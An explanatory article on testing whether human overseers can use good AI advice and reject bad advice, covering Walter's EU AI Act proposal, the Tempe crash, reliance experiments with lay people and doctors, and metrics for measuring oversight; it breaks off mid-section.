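# Testing whether people can use good AI advice and reject bad advice in high-risk systems

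## What is the requirement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Many AI systems that affect people's health, safety or rights produce advice, such as a risk score, a label on a scan or a ranking of job applicants. A person, the overseer, receives the advice and can overrule it. When the overseer must make or approve the decision, the arrangement is called a human-in-the-loop system. Lawmakers often rely on the overseer to catch the system's mistakes. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk.

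Johannes Walter, an economist at the ZEW research institute in Mannheim, argued in *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023) that lawmakers should stop assuming that human overseers will succeed. He proposed requiring a test, before each high-risk application goes into use, of whether people can recognise and use good advice, and recognise and correct bad advice. The test would cover the person and the software working together.

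### The Tempe crash

Walter's article for The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving test car in 2018. Walter writes that the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the driver to grow complacent, and that it alerted the driver to retake control 0.2 seconds before the collision.

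The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Walter's numbers are correct, but the story behind them is a bit different.

Uber was testing its driving software on a Volvo SUV in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat. The sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each switch erased the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It did not register a coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed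 a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the operator was supposed to intervene. The car made no sound when the pause began. It sounded an alert when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, to signal that it was starting to slow gradually, so "retake control" is Walter's interpretation of the alert. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

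An earlier alert might have helped, but the operator could have seen Herzberg without one. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She had put the phone in place before the car left the garage, so it is hard to blame her distraction on the final 19 minutes of automated driving in particular. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode since her training. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency" (poor monitoring of a machine that usually works) and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

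The case is useful to Walter because the oversight looked good on paper. The operator could take over at any moment by steering, braking or pushing down a red knob. She had completed three weeks of training and won a performance award. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars, and it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The last safeguard was therefore one person's attention. Uber could have checked that attention because a camera filmed her, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the videos.

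Still, the crash does not closely match a requirement about advice. The operator had no recommendation to assess because the car was driving itself, and her failure was that she did not watch it. A doctor who accepts a wrong label on a scan has at least seen the label. A short test with an examiner in the next seat also seems unlikely to have exposed the problem, since few people would stream television while being examined. The case supports testing oversight under ordinary working conditions. It is weaker evidence on whether people can tell good advice from bad, and Walter relies on other evidence for that, including a laboratory experiment of his own.

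### Two ways to fail

Once an overseer does look at the advice, there are four possibilities.

| | The overseer follows the advice | The overseer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Right decision | Under-reliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Error caught, though the overseer's own answer may also be wrong |

"Right" here means that the advice matches the reference answer, which the people scoring the test treat as correct. The bottom right cell is qualified because someone can spot an error without being able to correct it. For example, a doctor may distrust a wrong diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one.

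Walter gives real cases of both failures. For over-reliance, he cites Fussey and Murray, who found that British police using a facial recognition system believed it was about three times as accurate as it was. He also cites a *New York Times* report on the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a false facial recognition match. The arrest is the clearer example, because the police finding is about what officers believed and doesn't measure how many false matches they acted on. For under-reliance, he cites American judges who overruled algorithmic risk scores in ways that harmed defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that incarceration would have been considerably lower, with no loss to public safety, if the judges had followed the recommendations. Calling this under-reliance assumes that the algorithm's recommendation was right, which not everyone would accept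 in sentencing.

People may over-rely on AI advice because they lack the knowledge to see that it is wrong or the time to check it. Another cause, and the one psychologists have paid most attention to, is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. As Walter describes it, people prefer the algorithm's suggestion and disregard contradictory information from other sources, even when that information is accurate. A test that counts accepted errors measures over-reliance but doesn't show which cause produced it. The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a warning about automation bias will do little for a nurse who has forty seconds per case.

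Telling overseers to be more sceptical does not solve the problem either, because a person who distrusts everything will reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Interviewed by Andrews for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Walter named excessive reliance on the machine as a chief issue and distrust of sound recommendations as the opposite danger. The test therefore needs to include both right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, someone who could do the task unaided would get full marks by rejecting every recommendation unread.

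### Why an accuracy score and an override button are not enough

Developers already measure how often their systems are right, but even a high score does not show whether the people overseeing a system will improve its decisions or make them worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system gives right advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. One group of overseers accepts everything and makes 900 right decisions, the same as the software alone. A second group corrects 60 of the 100 errors but overrules 30 of the 900 right answers, so it makes 930 right decisions. A third group corrects the same 60 errors but overrules 90 right answers, so it makes 870, fewer than the software alone. The system's accuracy is 90% in all three cases. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, overseers who reject even a small share of the right advice can lose more right decisions than they gain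 by correcting errors.

Higher software accuracy can make the overseer worse at catching errors. The NTSB summarised decades of research on people who monitor automated systems, in settings from air traffic control to ship navigation, and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software may therefore reduce both the number of errors and the share of them that the overseer catches. One has to measure whether the combined result gets better or worse.

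The override button lets the overseer intervene but does not ensure that they will. The Tempe operator could have intervened until the moment of impact. *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One*, an article on the legal website Mondaq, separates a stated control (the policy that a person will review the output) from the mechanism that carries it out and from the evidence that the mechanism worked. A policy of "human review" can be accurate and still leave open how much time the reviewer has, what the reviewer sees, and whether rejecting the output brings a penalty. Auditors in other fields have long made this distinction. Walter's test would supply the evidence by measuring how often these people, with this screen and this workload, use the override when it is needed and how often they use it when it is not.

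### What Walter proposes

Walter wrote for the lawmakers who were then negotiating the AI Act, and he used its terms. A high-risk application is a use of AI that can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights and that the Act lists or defines as high-risk. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) includes education, employment, law enforcement and border management among its examples, and reports that the rules for these standalone systems will apply from December 2027. The provider develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or a police force, uses it. Before a high-risk system reaches the market, a conformity assessment determines whether it meets the Act's requirements.

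In the longer version, a ZEW policy brief of February 2023, Walter first wants Article 14, the Act's provision on human oversight, to acknowledge that oversight can fail. He then asks for mandatory tests of every high-risk application as part of the conformity assessment, which he places in Article 19 of the draft. The tests should establish whether people can judge the quality of the advice and overrule it when necessary. Where feasible, they should also try out information that might help, and Walter thinks feedback on the results of past decisions is the most promising kind. Because people in some real settings have overruled many erroneous recommendations, he disagrees with the view, which he attributes to the scholar Ben Green, that lawmakers should give up on human oversight altogether.

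In its simplest form, the brief's test compares actual outcomes under oversight with the outcomes that would have followed without human intervention. A hospital with a record of 1,000 cases, for example, would score the doctor's final decision in each case, then score the AI's advice as if it had been followed unchanged. The difference between the totals is what the doctors' interventions added or took away. This test doesn't need a second group of doctors, but sometimes the hypothetical outcome can't be known. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. The comparison also leaves out how doctors perform without any AI. If the software alone is right in 70% of cases, doctors with the software in 75% and doctors without it in 85%, the system passes even though the hospital would get more correct decisions without it.

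In The Parliament Magazine, Walter goes further and asks that the conformity assessment include randomised controlled trials to determine "if and how human oversight can be successful". In such a trial, researchers randomly assign overseers or cases to different arrangements, such as doctors alone, doctors with advice, and doctors with advice plus feedback. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results that is too large to be luck comes from the arrangement and not from one group having better doctors. The trial therefore shows how oversight can succeed as well as whether it can, which a comparison of one group's decisions with the software's own advice cannot do. It also costs much more than that comparison. Walter does not discuss the cost, and he does not set a pass mark, a number of participants or a rule for choosing them in either text.

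Choosing participants is hard because he makes the test part of conformity assessment, which takes place before a system is on the market and is mainly the provider's responsibility. The overseers mostly work for deployers. A company selling diagnostic software can recruit radiologists for a trial, but they will not be the radiologists of every hospital that later buys the product, and they will not have those hospitals' workloads.

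The two texts differ most on what should happen after a failed test. In the brief, nobody should rely on oversight that fails to prevent harm, makes it worse or introduces new bias, and Walter wants the Act to contain a mechanism that "limits or prohibits" such oversight. In the article, if an application shows or worsens biases that oversight cannot prevent, the system itself should not go into use in its current form.

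Regulators will have to choose between these consequences, or combine them, because they suit different failures. The brief's answer makes some sense for the third group in the invented example above, which did worse than the software alone. Taking away that group's power to overrule the software would improve results, assuming that 900 right decisions in 1,000 is good enough for the task. But if the software systematically underrates one group of patients and the doctors do not notice, removing the doctors leaves all those errors in place, and only the article's answer protects the patients.

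## How well do people tell good AI advice from bad?

Whether overseers should keep the power to overrule a system depends on how well they use that power. Researchers have studied this with members of the public estimating numbers of dots and with doctors diagnosing patients. In most of the experiments, right advice improves people's answers and wrong advice worsens them, so people don't reliably tell the two apart. They can do so to some extent, but their success varies a lot with the task and with what else they know.

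### An experiment with dots

Walter's own evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Jan Biermann of the University of Hamburg and John Horton of MIT. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) reports results from 1,565 people in the United States, recruited in December 2021 through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants had 60 seconds to estimate how many dots an image contained. The images held between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in that time.

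In each of 16 rounds, participants looked at an image and entered a guess, then saw the same image with an algorithm's estimate and entered a revised guess. Each guess earned 15 cents if it was exact and less the further off it was, with nothing for a guess off by more than 749 dots.

The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas, took the average and scaled it up to the whole image. This method is sensible if the dots are evenly spread. But the researchers made the algorithm sample only from the edges and packed the dots more densely in the centre, so its estimates were far too low.

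Four groups received this bad advice in every round. The first got only the advice. The second also got an explanation, with the sampled squares drawn on the image and a short text on how the algorithm used them. The text did not mention that the estimates were too low, but the researchers thought participants had enough information to work it out. The third group got the advice and feedback, seeing the correct number after each round. The fourth got the advice with both the explanation and the feedback.

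Biermann and colleagues measured how far the revised guesses were from the advice and from the true number. They compared logarithms, partly because a few people typed enormous numbers. On this scale, a distance of 0.69 means one number is twice the other.

| Group | People | Average distance from the advice | Average distance from the true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 324 | 0.426 | 0.897 |
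| Advice and explanation | 314 | 0.842 | 1.258 |
| Advice and feedback | 312 | 0.711 | 0.479 |
| Advice, explanation and feedback | 313 | 0.969 | 0.792 |

In the advice-only group, a distance of 0.897 means that revised guesses were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5, like answering 800 when the image has 2,000 dots. The explanation made people move away from the advice, but their guesses got worse, and the typical factor rose to about 3.5. With feedback instead, it fell to about 1.6. In the group that got both, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the advice-only group.

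The researchers interpret the explanation result to mean that people could detect the bias but not correct it. This makes sense, because someone who realises that an estimate of 1,200 is too low still doesn't know whether the answer is 1,500 or 3,000.

It is harder to say why feedback worked. Participants could see from the correct number how bad the algorithm and their own guesses were, and they could also use it as a starting point for the next image. Their estimates were often very close to the truth, apparently because they took the last correct number and judged whether the new image had more dots or fewer. This strategy does not require assessing the advice. Biermann and colleagues did not run a group with feedback and no algorithm, which they acknowledge would have helped to separate these effects.

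The advice-only group may not have been wrong to follow the advice, which was bad but still better than most people's own guesses. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the group's initial guesses were on average. The clearest mistakes came from participants whose first guess already lay between the advice and the true number, and who lost money by moving towards the advice.

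A fifth group, of 302 people, received both the explanation and the feedback, but the quality of the advice varied. In every second round the dots were evenly spread, which made the same algorithm accurate. Participants stayed closer to the advice in these good rounds, and seeing it do well there did not make them follow it more closely in the bad ones. The researchers take this as some evidence that people can judge when to use an algorithm. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured the distance between the revised guess and the advice. Feedback had already helped people guess near the true number, and good advice is also near the true number, so the distance would shrink in the good rounds even for someone who ignored the advice.

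### What changed between 2022 and 2025

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in the first version of the paper, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, which covered the 1,263 people in the first four groups. A credence good is something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. Their main finding was that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. The 2025 version puts this argument in an appendix, with a warning that it depends heavily on the task, and its abstract instead reports some evidence that people can assess advice thoughtfully.

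The researchers also changed their claim about explanations. In the 2022 abstract, they wrote that explaining the algorithm "remarkably decreases" people's performance. By 2025 they concluded only that it "does not improve" performance and may hurt it. The sample for this comparison is the same size, so new participants do not account for the change. In the later version, they describe a problem with very low guesses. Of the 20,208 revised guesses in these groups, 1,294 were below 100, although every image had at least 942 dots, and such guesses were more common among people who had seen the explanation. When the researchers removed them, the harm from the explanation shrank a lot but remained just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

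Nobody knows why the explanation produced these guesses. Guesses of zero became rarer over the rounds, which fits the theory that some participants were at first rushing to get to another task. Others may have thought they should count only the dots inside the squares, but most of the low guesses were too low even for that. Someone who types 40 for an image with 2,000 dots probably isn't misjudging the algorithm, so the softer conclusion seems right.

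Walter had already used the softer wording in his February 2023 policy brief, even though he was citing the 2022 version. He was less careful in his Parliament Magazine article, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, where he wrote that people do not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when they receive an explanation. But people who got the explanation gave answers about twice as far from the advice as those who did not, so they gave the bad advice less weight but still failed to find a better answer.

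The 2025 version arguably supports Walter's proposal better than the version he had when he made it. Testing people before each application is useful if they can judge an algorithm's advice in some settings but not in others, whereas there would be little point if they never could.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Guessing dots requires no training, so studies of professionals are more relevant to high-risk applications. Some researchers plant errors in the advice to guarantee there are enough to study. Others rely on the mistakes a real system makes, which are rarer but closer to what professionals would encounter at work.

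The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians registered in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

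In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied natural errors. They gave 46 physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each about skin conditions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone, then saw a language-model system's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer and could change their own. The researchers did not tell them in advance that some of the system's answers were wrong.

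*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) also used natural errors, but in spoken consultations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients, and the researchers chose difficult cases. In some consultations, selected at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses on the screen. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

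| Study | Source of the wrong advice | Results with right advice | Results with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted in 12 of the last 40 mammograms | 79.7% to 82.3% correct, depending on experience | 19.8% to 45.5% correct, depending on experience |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Planted in three of six cases for half the physicians | Average score of 84.9% when all the advice was right | Average score of 73.3% when half the advice was wrong |
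| Chanda and colleagues | Natural, in 92 of 736 decisions | 73% correct alone, 90% after seeing the advice | 52% correct alone, 34% after seeing the advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Natural | Right and wrong advice together: correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of cases, against 62.3% without the assistant | Doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, against 38.8% when they had not seen it |

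The figures are not directly comparable. In the Pakistani trial, the 73.3% averages all six cases, including the three with sound advice, so it understates the harm from flawed advice in the other three. If both groups did equally well on the sound cases, the second group's average on the flawed ones was about 62%. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with partly wrong advice did worse than physicians with none.

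The split for Chanda and colleagues comes from their published counts, but they emphasise two other figures. When physicians were wrong at first and the system was right, the physicians switched to the right answer in 64.3% of cases. When physicians were right at first and the system was wrong, they kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. The second figure rests on only 48 decisions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. Still, physicians who deferred to the system blindly would have scored close to zero on that measure.

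Cusacovich and colleagues made a comparison that the other studies lack. They ran the assistant in the background during the unassisted consultations, so they knew what it would have suggested. In 38.8% of the cases where it was wrong, doctors made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion. Hard cases can mislead the doctor and the software in the same way, so a study that counts every shared error as over-reliance will exaggerate the problem. The figure was 17 percentage points higher when doctors saw the wrong suggestion, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

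Professionals sometimes do much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 of the 120, or a tenth, as harm from adopting the prediction, although the pathologists may have got some of the other 108 wrong anyway. In an older example that *Black Box Warning* cites, clinicians accepted a quarter of the automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They presumably rejected the rest, but the accepted errors led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

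### Good advice that people do not use

People can also fail to use good advice, which is easy to miss when researchers concentrate on planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model and their usual resources with physicians who had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

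Some of this is probably under-reliance, but the physicians may also never have received the good answers, since a chatbot's output depends on what the user asks. Telling these apart would require comparing what each physician saw on the screen with what the physician then decided.

Across many tasks, when the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports this finding, drawing on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of experiments on people working with AI. It gives examples from baggage screening, face matching and the detection of fake reviews. The problem persists with more recent systems. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses,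 but doctors with AI did no better than the AI alone.

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave 521 right answers out of 736 alone and 608 with the system's advice. They would have given 644 if they had accepted every answer from the system, and 692 if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the system had it. The advice helped, but the physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than they saved by rejecting bad advice.

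*Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, describes a 2021 experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had matched the two sets of estimates to be almost identical. When the students could adjust the estimates, more of them chose the model, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less when they did, whereas an overseer is supposed to stop the worst mistakes.

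### Why people fail

People have trouble judging advice partly because of anchoring, the tendency to start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. In the dot experiment, participants' first guesses in the first round were widely scattered, but their revised guesses clustered around the algorithm's advice once they saw it. In the second round, even the guesses they made before seeing new advice clustered around the algorithm's number from the first round. Asking people for their own opinion first therefore does not guarantee an independent opinion, at least when they have seen advice on similar cases.

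To move away from the anchor, the overseer has to check the advice, which takes time. None of the trials above varied the time available, so they don't show how much of the failure comes from haste. They suggest that AI advice doesn't automatically free up time for checking. Consultations in the Spanish study took 10.7% longer with the assistant. In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also describes, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. If a hospital introduces AI advice to see more patients per hour, its doctors may have too little time to find errors in the advice.

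Extra time helps only if the overseer has something to check the advice against. Participants in the dot study had only the same image as the algorithm, so noticing the bias did not lead them to the right number. The students in Zurich had only a short profile of each person, so they probably couldn't tell which estimates were badly wrong.

In the dermatology study, the system that gave the answer also selected the citations, so they were not an independent check. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one citation supported the system's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support for the system's.

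When the overseer and the advice still disagree after checking, it is sensible to go with whichever is more often right in such cases. Most people don't know which that is, because they rarely have a record of the system's errors and even more rarely have one of their own. In the dermatology study, exactly one of the physician and the system was right in 219 decisions, and in 171 of those it was the system. A physician with no other reason to prefer either answer should therefore have switched to the system's. But no one told the physicians these figures or gave them feedback on their answers during the study.

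People can also reject correct advice for reasons that have little to do with the case. Psychologists writing for In-Mind argue that overseers want to feel useful, underestimate how accurate AI systems are, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. But two thirds of the students in Zurich preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate person when they had to hand over the decision completely. Biermann and colleagues note that people's willingness to trust an algorithm depends partly on whether they see the task as objective.

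### When the overseer knows something the system does not

The best-known success comes from child welfare. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the staff who screen reports of suspected abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A risk score helped the staff to decide which reports to investigate, and for a time a software fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The staff overruled many of the erroneous recommendations, which is why Walter cites the study in defence of human oversight. (In his magazine article he places it in the United Kingdom.)

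The likely explanation is that the staff had information of their own. A score calculated from administrative records can reflect only what is in those records, but a screener also knows what the caller reported. If a teacher calls about a child with fresh injuries and the screen shows a low score, the screener has a reason to doubt the score, even without understanding the algorithm or knowing how often it fails. The call also gives the screener a basis for a better decision, which the participants in the dot experiment lacked.

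This advantage has limits. If the fault is in a part of the record that the screener never sees, and the call contains nothing unusual, the screener has little basis for doubting the score. A screener may also give too much weight to a vivid phone call and overrule a correct score. Measuring how well staff judge the scores therefore requires counting the correct scores they overruled as well as the erroneous ones they rejected.

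A fair test therefore has to give overseers the information they would have at work. Screeners would look worse than they are if the test showed them only the records that the software uses, and better if it included a full recording of the call when staff normally get a two-line summary.

### From lay people to experts

Some results of the dot experiment also hold for experts. Wrong advice made radiologists and dermatologists less accurate too, so professional training does not make people immune. Experience helped in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, but even the very experienced radiologists were right only 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. Explanations were of limited help to clinicians too. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the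 effect.

The size of the effects may not carry over to real work. Biermann and colleagues warn against reading much into how closely their participants followed the advice, because this depends on the task. Their participants had no relevant skill, little money at stake and no way to look anything up. A doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, but a doctor on a ward also has other patients waiting, while participants in a study have nothing else to do. Most of the medical trials used written cases or simulated patients, so they were not much closer to real work.

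The feedback result is the least certain to apply to work such as radiology. Participants in the dot task learned the correct answer within seconds, and it was a useful starting point for their next estimate. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and that result is little help in reading the next patient's scan.

Errors were also far more common in some of these studies than they would be with a good system. In the Pakistani trial, half the advice given to one group was wrong, as was 30% of the advice in the later part of the mammogram study. In the lung pathology trial, 2.3% was wrong. Since people are worse at catching errors when errors are rare, a result at one error rate may not hold at another.

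## How is the use of advice measured?

A group that gets wrong advice half the time will make more mistakes than a group that gets it 2% of the time, even if both are equally good at judging advice. Researchers therefore score people separately on right and wrong advice, but they disagree about how.

In an invented example, a doctor decides whether each of 1,000 scans shows a fracture. An AI system is right on 900 of them. Working alone, the doctor is right on 740 of those 900 and on 60 of the other 100, for a total of 800. She then sees the AI's advice and can change her answers. Of the 160 scans where the AI was right and she was wrong, she switches to the AI's answer on 120. Of the 60 where she was right and the AI was wrong, she keeps her answer on 30 and switches to the AI's on the other 30. Her other answers don't change.

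### Two rates and a formula

Three numbers are enough to work out how well the doctor and the AI do together:

- The AI's accuracy, *a*, is the share of cases in which the advice is right. Here it is 90%.
- The correction rate, *c*, is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision is right. The doctor ends up right on 30 of 100, so it is 30%.
- The wrongful override rate, *o*, is the share of cases with right advice in which the final decision is wrong. The doctor ends up wrong on 40 of 900, so it is about 4.4%.

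The accuracy of the team is then

team accuracy = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part covers the right advice that the doctor leaves alone (86% of all cases) and the second covers the errors she corrects (3%), so the team is right 89% of the time. The AI alone would score *a*. Subtracting *a* from the formula shows that the team beats the AI only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* · *o*

She therefore has to correct more errors than she introduces. She corrects 30 and introduces 40, so the team makes ten fewer correct decisions than the AI.

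Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The doctor scored 80% alone and 89% with advice, so the advice helped her a lot, but the AI alone scored 90%, so there was no complementarity. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which the team has to beat only the AI. The paper also warns that complementarity can be luck. If a system is right on seven of ten questions, someone who rejects three of its answers at random will beat it about 18% of the time.

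The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right on 990 of the 1,000 scans and the doctor still corrects 30% of its errors, which is now only three. She then does more harm than good if she wrongly overrules more than three of the 990 right answers, about 0.3%. At her old rate of 4.4% she would overrule 44, and the team would score about 95% against the AI's 99%. More patients would get the right diagnosis than before, but the doctor would be further behind the software. In practice her rates might change too, since Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI and too little on less skilled AI.

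The formula counts every mistake equally, but in medicine some mistakes often do more harm than others. If accepting a bad piece of advice does *k* times as much harm as overruling a good one, the overseer is worth having when *k*(1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *a* · *o*. The doctor in the first example is worth having if *k* is more than about 1.3. With the 99% system and her old override rate, *k* would have to be nearly 15. Someone has to choose *k*, and a hospital and its patients may choose different values.

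Researchers can also use the two rates to adjust for a test with an unrealistic share of wrong advice. If half the advice in a test were wrong, this doctor would score 63%, although the same behaviour gives 89% at work. Putting the real system's accuracy into the formula corrects for this if she behaves the same way when errors are rarer, which is doubtful.

### Comparing answers before and after the advice

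The doctor's correction rate of 30% means she got 70 scans wrong after seeing the AI's bad advice, but the AI didn't mislead her on all of them. She got 40 of those wrong without any help, so the advice changed a right answer into a wrong one on only 30.

To separate these cases, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then calculate two figures:

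- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. The doctor's is 120 out of 160, or 75%.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. The doctor's is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

Someone with perfect scores on both figures switches answers exactly when switching helps. Someone who follows all the advice scores 100% on the first figure and 0% on the second, and someone who never changes an answer scores the reverse.

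The same correction rate can reflect different problems. The doctor was initially right on 60% of the scans with wrong advice and kept half of those answers, which gives a correction rate of 30%. Another doctor might initially be right on only 30% of them and keep every correct answer, which gives the same rate. The first doctor needs help standing by her judgement, while the second needs to get better at reading scans.

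Schemmer and colleagues tried the method on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong for half of them. One group saw only the AI's answer, while the other also saw the words that had influenced that answer most.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
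| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

The researchers conclude that people in the first group could recognise wrong advice fairly well, because they usually kept their right answers. The self-reliance figure alone is not enough to support this conclusion.

People usually kept their first answer, whether it was right or wrong. Since the reviews were either genuine or fake, a relative AI reliance of 29.6% means that people kept their first answer in 70.4% of the cases where it was wrong and the advice was right. They also kept it in 71.9% of the cases where it was right and the advice was wrong.

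The group with the highlighted words did a bit better, keeping 61.1% of their wrong answers and 69.5% of their right ones. Advice also raised this group's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and lowered the other group's by 1.6 points, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, participants kept about 36% of their wrong answers and 65% of their right ones, a much wider gap.

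This method ignores every case where the first answer and the advice agree. In the fracture example, that removes 780 of the 1,000 scans, including the 40 that the doctor and the AI both got wrong. An overseer who looks again and catches a shared mistake gets no credit for it.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice can also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces never ask for this first answer, and that people may become attached to an answer once they have given it. Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people who answered first followed the AI less often and were less accurate than people who saw the advice immediately.

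For yes-or-no decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show how to calculate the correction rate and the wrongful override rate from three overall percentages, without needing a first answer. Suppose a hospital knows that its AI is right in 90% of cases, that its doctors follow the advice in 93%, and that their final decisions are right in 89%. The doctors overrule the AI in 7% of cases and are right one percentage point less often than it is, so they must have corrected it in 3% of cases and wrongly overruled it in 4%.

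### Sensitivity and readiness to overrule

An overseer can correct more errors by getting better at spotting them or by overruling more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. In oversight, wrong advice is the signal, so overruling wrong advice is a hit and overruling right advice is a false alarm.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, where *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate:

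sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

criterion = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower percentages become negative. A sensitivity of zero means the person overrules right and wrong advice equally often. A higher criterion means the person needs stronger evidence before overruling.

For the doctor, *H* is her correction rate of 30% and *F* is her wrongful override rate of 4.4%. Z(30%) is −0.52 and Z(4.4%) is −1.70, so her sensitivity is 1.18 and her criterion is 1.11.

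The same calculation works for her first answers, which she gave before seeing the advice. They contradicted it on 60 of the 100 scans where the AI was wrong and 160 of the 900 where it was right. The table compares these answers with her final ones, and with what the theory predicts if she becomes even more reluctant to overrule the AI.

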